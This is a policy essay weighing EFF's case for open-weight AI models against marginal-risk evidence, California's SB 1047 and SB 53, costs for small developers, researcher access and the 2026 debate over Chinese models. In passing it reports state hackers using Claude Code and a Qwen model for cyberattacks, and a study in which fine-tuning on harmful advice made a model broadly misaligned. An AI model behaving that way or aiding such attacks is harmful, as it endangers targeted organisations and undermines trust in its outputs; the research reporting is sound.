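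OpenAI came closer to the right experiment before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber tasks, as a well-equipped attacker would. The altered gpt-oss still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk. Compared with existing open models, it might have added slightly to biological capabilities, but it did not advance them substantially. OpenAI had an interest in finding that its model was safe to release, but it tested marginal risk against both baselines that matter, closed models and existing open ones, while it could still have kept the weights private.

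Regulators probably have less time now than during the consultation to act before a dangerous capability in closed models reaches open ones. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated, using an index that combines many benchmarks, that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The lag in dangerous abilities may differ from the lag in benchmark scores, and the gap varies from task to task. But Kimi K3's near-parity with the best American models in July 2026 also suggests that the lag is short. Three months is too little time for an agency to notice a dangerous capability in a closed model, write a rule and put it into force.

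Evidence from documented misuse is less conclusive. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported malware that used an open-weight Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, to generate commands to run on infected computers. The team linked the malware to a Russian state hacking group. The commands collected files and system information, which ordinary malware has done for decades, so the model seems to have added little. The most striking case that year involved a closed model. Anthropic reported in November that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations, and that the AI had carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic detected the campaign and banned the accounts.

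That case supports both positions. It confirms that closed models do not keep serious attackers out, which raises the baseline risk and lowers the marginal risk of open models. But the public learned of the campaign because the developer could see it. Nobody can observe similar activity on privately run weights, so the shortage of documented cases is weak evidence that such activity is rare.

By the letter's standard, the evidence of marginal risk is clear for abusive imagery, where NTIA had already found it in 2024. For biological weapons, the OpenAI test suggests that the increase in risk was small in mid-2025, but it doesn't show whether that holds for the more capable models released since. For cyberattacks, the 2025 evidence does not meet the standard either. Mythos strengthens the case for concern, because an open model of equal ability would make those skills available to anyone.

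Under a strict reading of the letter, the government would wait until such a model was public and had caused harm. But the signatories also asked for better standards for testing and releasing open models. Tests like OpenAI's could provide the evidence they wanted before a developer decides whether to release a model, if someone other than the developer checked them.

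## Licensing, competition and access for researchers

Independent testing before release costs money, as does the legal work that goes with any duty to prove a model safe. EFF's third argument is that large companies can bear these costs and others often can't. The pieces of it are scattered over EFF's own letter on SB 1047 and the joint letter to the Commerce Department. Put together, they run like this:

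1. Part of the cost of complying with a release rule is fixed, so a small developer pays about as much as a large one.
2. Developers who publish weights cannot control what other people do with them.
3. A rule that makes developers answer for later use, or keep the power to shut a model down, is therefore harder to meet with an open model than with a closed one.
4. Such rules discourage small and open developers, and customers end up depending on a few large companies.

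Suppose that testing one model and documenting the results costs a fixed $2 million. A company with $10 million in annual revenue would spend a fifth of it on compliance, and a company with $10 billion would spend 0.02 percent. If the small company had 10,000 customers and the large one had 10 million, the small company would need an extra $200 from each customer to recover the cost, and the large one would need 20 cents.

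A developer's size and the openness of its models raise separate problems, though. A start-up that sells access to a closed model may struggle with the fixed cost of compliance, but it can monitor its customers and switch the model off. Meta could easily afford to comply, but could not recall weights it had published. A rule that exempted small developers might therefore still deter Meta from publishing, and small firms that build on Meta's models would lose access to future releases.

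In *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society*, EFF and its co-signatories warn only in a footnote that licensing under export controls "could disproportionately harm small firms". They do not estimate the harm.

### EFF's letter on SB 1047

EFF's most detailed statement on the subject is Tsukayama's letter of 26 March 2024 to the California senate, which took a "support if amended" position on SB 1047 (EFF, 2024). Tsukayama wrote that developers should assess the harms their systems could cause as standard practice. But she objected that the bill was so unclear that few people would know how to comply, which would favour "only those corporations with the most money".

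Tsukayama pointed out that the bill defined a safety incident partly as a model engaging in a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" without a user's request, but defined neither "sustained sequence" nor "unsafe behavior". It listed several hazardous capabilities and then added other threats "of comparable severity", without specifying who would compare them or how. Developers could face criminal penalties if they wrongly concluded that a model was safe. The bill allowed 30 days to correct good-faith errors, but she doubted that problems would always appear within that time.

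Tsukayama also objected on privacy grounds. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to collect personal information about their customers, keep records for seven years and hand them to the state on request. They would also have needed a way to shut a model down. She feared that officials could use these powers against models that people were using lawfully.

She quoted an example from Narayanan and Kapoor to show why a developer can't simply build a safe model. A language model can write a convincing phishing email, which tricks the reader into clicking a link. The email may contain nothing malicious, because the danger is in the linked web page, which isn't part of the model's input. The only way to stop the model from writing phishing emails is therefore to stop it from writing emails at all. The example is persuasive where harmful and harmless requests look alike,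 but less so where a developer can often recognise a harmful request, such as one for instructions for growing a dangerous virus.

EFF wanted the legislature to keep only the part of the bill that would have created CalCompute, a publicly owned cloud computing cluster. Tsukayama saw it as an answer to a market "where only large companies can afford to participate". She insisted that California pay for it in full, so that the cluster would not depend on the companies it was meant to compete with.

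This argument concerns access to the market, and other organisations made the case for open source. In August 2024, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), all of which publish or host open models, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener. They said that developers of open models could not responsibly certify how strangers would use or modify them, just as the maker of a word processor could not guarantee that nobody would type a ransom note. They also thought the bill defined open-source AI too narrowly, because many developers release weights with some legal or technical limits on use. Like EFF, they welcomed CalCompute.

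### The veto and SB 53

Lawmakers amended SB 1047 nine times after EFF's letter, according to the dates in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Some changes addressed EFF's objections. The August amendments replaced the criminal penalty with civil ones, and the final text limited the duty to shut a model down to copies under the developer's control, a change that mattered a lot for open weights. But the checks on computing customers stayed in the bill. EFF does not seem to have announced a new position on any later version.

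Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for a reason that does not support EFF's argument. In his veto message, reprinted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He worried that such a law would give the public a false sense of security, whereas EFF had worried about burdens on developers with little money.

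A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill from Wiener. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but puts the main duties only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Developers below the revenue line must publish a much shorter notice, with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

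SB 53 does not require licences, identification of computing customers or a shutdown switch. The plan it requires must cover the security of unreleased weights, so the law does not treat publishing them as a security failure. SB 53 also revives CalCompute, but only requires a consortium to report on how to build the cluster by 1 January 2027, if the legislature provides money. EFF had asked for little beyond a fully funded cluster. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis from September 2025, shortly before the bill became law, lists EFF as neither a supporter nor an opponent.

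The law is the best evidence against EFF's argument about size, because it evidently shows that legislators can write duties that spare small developers. Under the $500 million threshold, the small company in the invented example would pay almost nothing, and the cost would be minor for the large one.

But thresholds also have problems. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face warned that start-ups and universities would soon pass a fixed computing threshold as computing got cheaper. SB 53 addresses this only by having a state department recommend updates each year. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected to the revenue threshold. They argued that a small company could build a dangerous model, and cited DeepSeek as proof that small companies can build powerful ones. An expert group convened by Newsom gave the same warning. If legislators accept it and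 extend the duties to smaller firms, EFF's concern about fixed costs will return.

A revenue threshold also does not address openness. The same business groups complained that SB 53 did not clearly free developers from responsibility for models that unrelated people had substantially modified. Any open-weights developer large enough to fall under the law faces that uncertainty.

### What researchers can do with the weights

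EFF and its co-signers claim in a joint letter that open models cost less to study, are easier to fine-tune and let other scientists repeat an experiment. Researchers can trace and alter an open model's inner workings, and because the published file stays the same for years, others can repeat their experiments on exactly the same model. Developers of closed models, by contrast, update and retire them when they choose.

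Soligo, Turner and colleagues relied on open weights in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) to study why a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples sometimes starts to behave badly in general. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on harmful medical advice, and it began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They compared its internal activity during good and bad answers and found a pattern that accompanied the bad ones. When they removed that pattern as the model ran, most of the bad behaviour went away. Removing the same pattern also reduced bad behaviour in copies fine-tuned on different harmful data, which suggests that the copies had gone wrong in a similar way.

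They could not have done this through an ordinary paid service, which does not let customers read or alter a model's internal activity. Paid access is still useful. Other researchers had discovered the effect earlier that year, largely by using OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service on its closed GPT-4o model. They could show that the model's behaviour changed, but could not examine its internal activity to see why.

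Developers could instead give vetted researchers supervised access to the weights, perhaps on the company's own computers. The joint letter cites a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues to show that auditors need to see a model's inner workings. But the paper also discusses technical, physical and legal safeguards that would let auditors do so without the developer publishing anything. Supervised access could well be enough for an audit of one dangerous model.

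Access controlled by a company works less well for ordinary science. The company decides who gets access and can withdraw it, and a graduate student who doubts a published result needs the same permission as the original team. A regulator could require companies to admit independent researchers, but someone would still have to choose them.

The Qwen experiment also shows a limit to EFF's case. It used a model with 14 billion parameters, which is far too small for a rule like SB 53 to cover, so restricting only the most capable models would not have affected the study. Such a restriction would make it harder for researchers to check whether the findings hold in the strongest models, though supervised access could partly make up for that. Some audits also require more than the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none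 came with the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

### Cohn and Whittaker on concentration

Cohn has made a related argument about competition among technology companies that hold large amounts of personal data, though not about AI models. In August 2026, two months after leaving EFF, she told Thomson in *Exclusive interview with Cindy Cohn* that it was laughable to expect the few billionaires who run these companies to stand up to the Trump administration. If many more companies were competing, she said, it would be "a lot harder for the government to strong-arm them".

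Her point applies fairly well to AI. When the Commerce Department sent one letter to Anthropic in June 2026, customers all over the world lost two models. Officials would have had a much harder time cutting off access if hundreds of companies had been running copies of the same weights. But having more companies doesn't guarantee that they will resist government demands. Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, refused the Pentagon's demands and went to court, which a start-up might not have been able to afford. Cohn told Thomson that most companies comply with government demands for data because the law requires it.

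Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, doubts that open models do much to break up the market. Whittaker (2026), in *Open Source*, an interview published by the AI Now Institute, grants that they are useful. A factory can run one without sending its data to a cloud company, and Signal uses a small open model to blur faces in photographs. But she objects that people expect open-source AI to spread power as open-source software arguably did. Even when weights are published, building and running large models still takes enormous amounts of data, labour and computing power, and a few companies still control most of the infrastructure. Those companies also still have the customers, the distribution networks and the ability to set technical standards.

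Much of the evidence supports Cohn's view. A start-up that downloads a large model usually has to rent computers to run it, often from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. But it can move the same weights to another cloud, which gives it some protection against high prices. In September 2026 the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a general capability index and cost 60 percent as much, according to Mozilla. So open weights can weaken companies that sell access to models while strengthening companies that sell computing.

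EFF proposed public computing as a remedy for the shortage of computing power two years before Whittaker's interview. Mozilla describes how a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. California has so far only required planning for a public cluster. Such a cluster would still need chips from the same few suppliers, and it would not give anyone Google's or Microsoft's access to customers. Whittaker's criticism is therefore a reason to do more than protect open weights, but not a reason to restrict them, and she does not propose restricting them.

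### The July 2026 dispute over Chinese models

The competition argument was tested most publicly in the debate over the Trump administration's possible ban on Chinese models. On 22 July 2026 the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies objected to a ban in a letter that the Atlantic Council quotes. They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders used open-weight models in their products. They argued that a ban would "entrench incumbents" and raise American firms' costs while foreign competitors kept using the models.

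Two days later, a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a broader letter, Fortune (2026) reports. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) says that open weights let businesses choose a cheaper model for simple tasks, keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. It admits that published weights carry "real and distinct risks". It asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions", and it does not mention China.

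The signatories have clear commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips, and every additional model creates demand for them, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. Fellow signatories Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers that run the models. Developers of closed models have the opposite interest. On the day of the start-ups' letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open weights, and that closed-model companies stood to gain from the scrutiny. Anthropic did not sign the Nvidia letter. OpenAI and Google were missing from it at first but signed within days, after their absence had drawn attention, according to Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026).

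Amodei answered on 27 July in the statement Anthropic published. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", he wrote, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and give customers more control, and that they strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he feared it would help attackers more, because an attacker might make a virus quickly while a defence took years.

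Instead of a ban, Amodei proposed tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so Amodei thinks it helps Chinese companies keep up despite chip controls. The lower computing needs also make it attractive to small American developers, and the Nvidia letter's signatories defend it as a common and legitimate technique. Both sides say they want targeted rules against abuse, but deciding what counts as abuse will be difficult.

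Amodei's testing proposal would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, so it largely avoids the problem of fixed costs. But it could still restrict open models. If testers found that users could easily remove a model's safeguards, the developer of a closed model could fix or monitor it, while the developer of an open one might have to keep the weights private. Amodei would base that decision on the test results, and he hopes new training methods will make open models safer. A ban on Chinese models, by contrast, would have put no compliance costs on American developers, but it would have taken a cheap alternative away from their customers. Mozilla reports that by September Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

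EFF seems to have stayed out of the argument. It did not sign the Nvidia letter, though nearly all the signatories are companies and Mozilla did sign. None of the EFF blog titles collected by TagTeam, a feed archive at Harvard, between 30 June and 22 July concerns open-weight models. The closest EFF has come to a position is the June article by Noble and McSherry, who wrote that AI rules should be "no more burdensome than necessary to protect the public" and should treat companies evenly. A ban on models from one country would be hard to reconcile with that. Mandatory testing of every capable model, open or closed, might meet the call for even treatment, but EFF has not said whether it would accept the extra burden on open developers.
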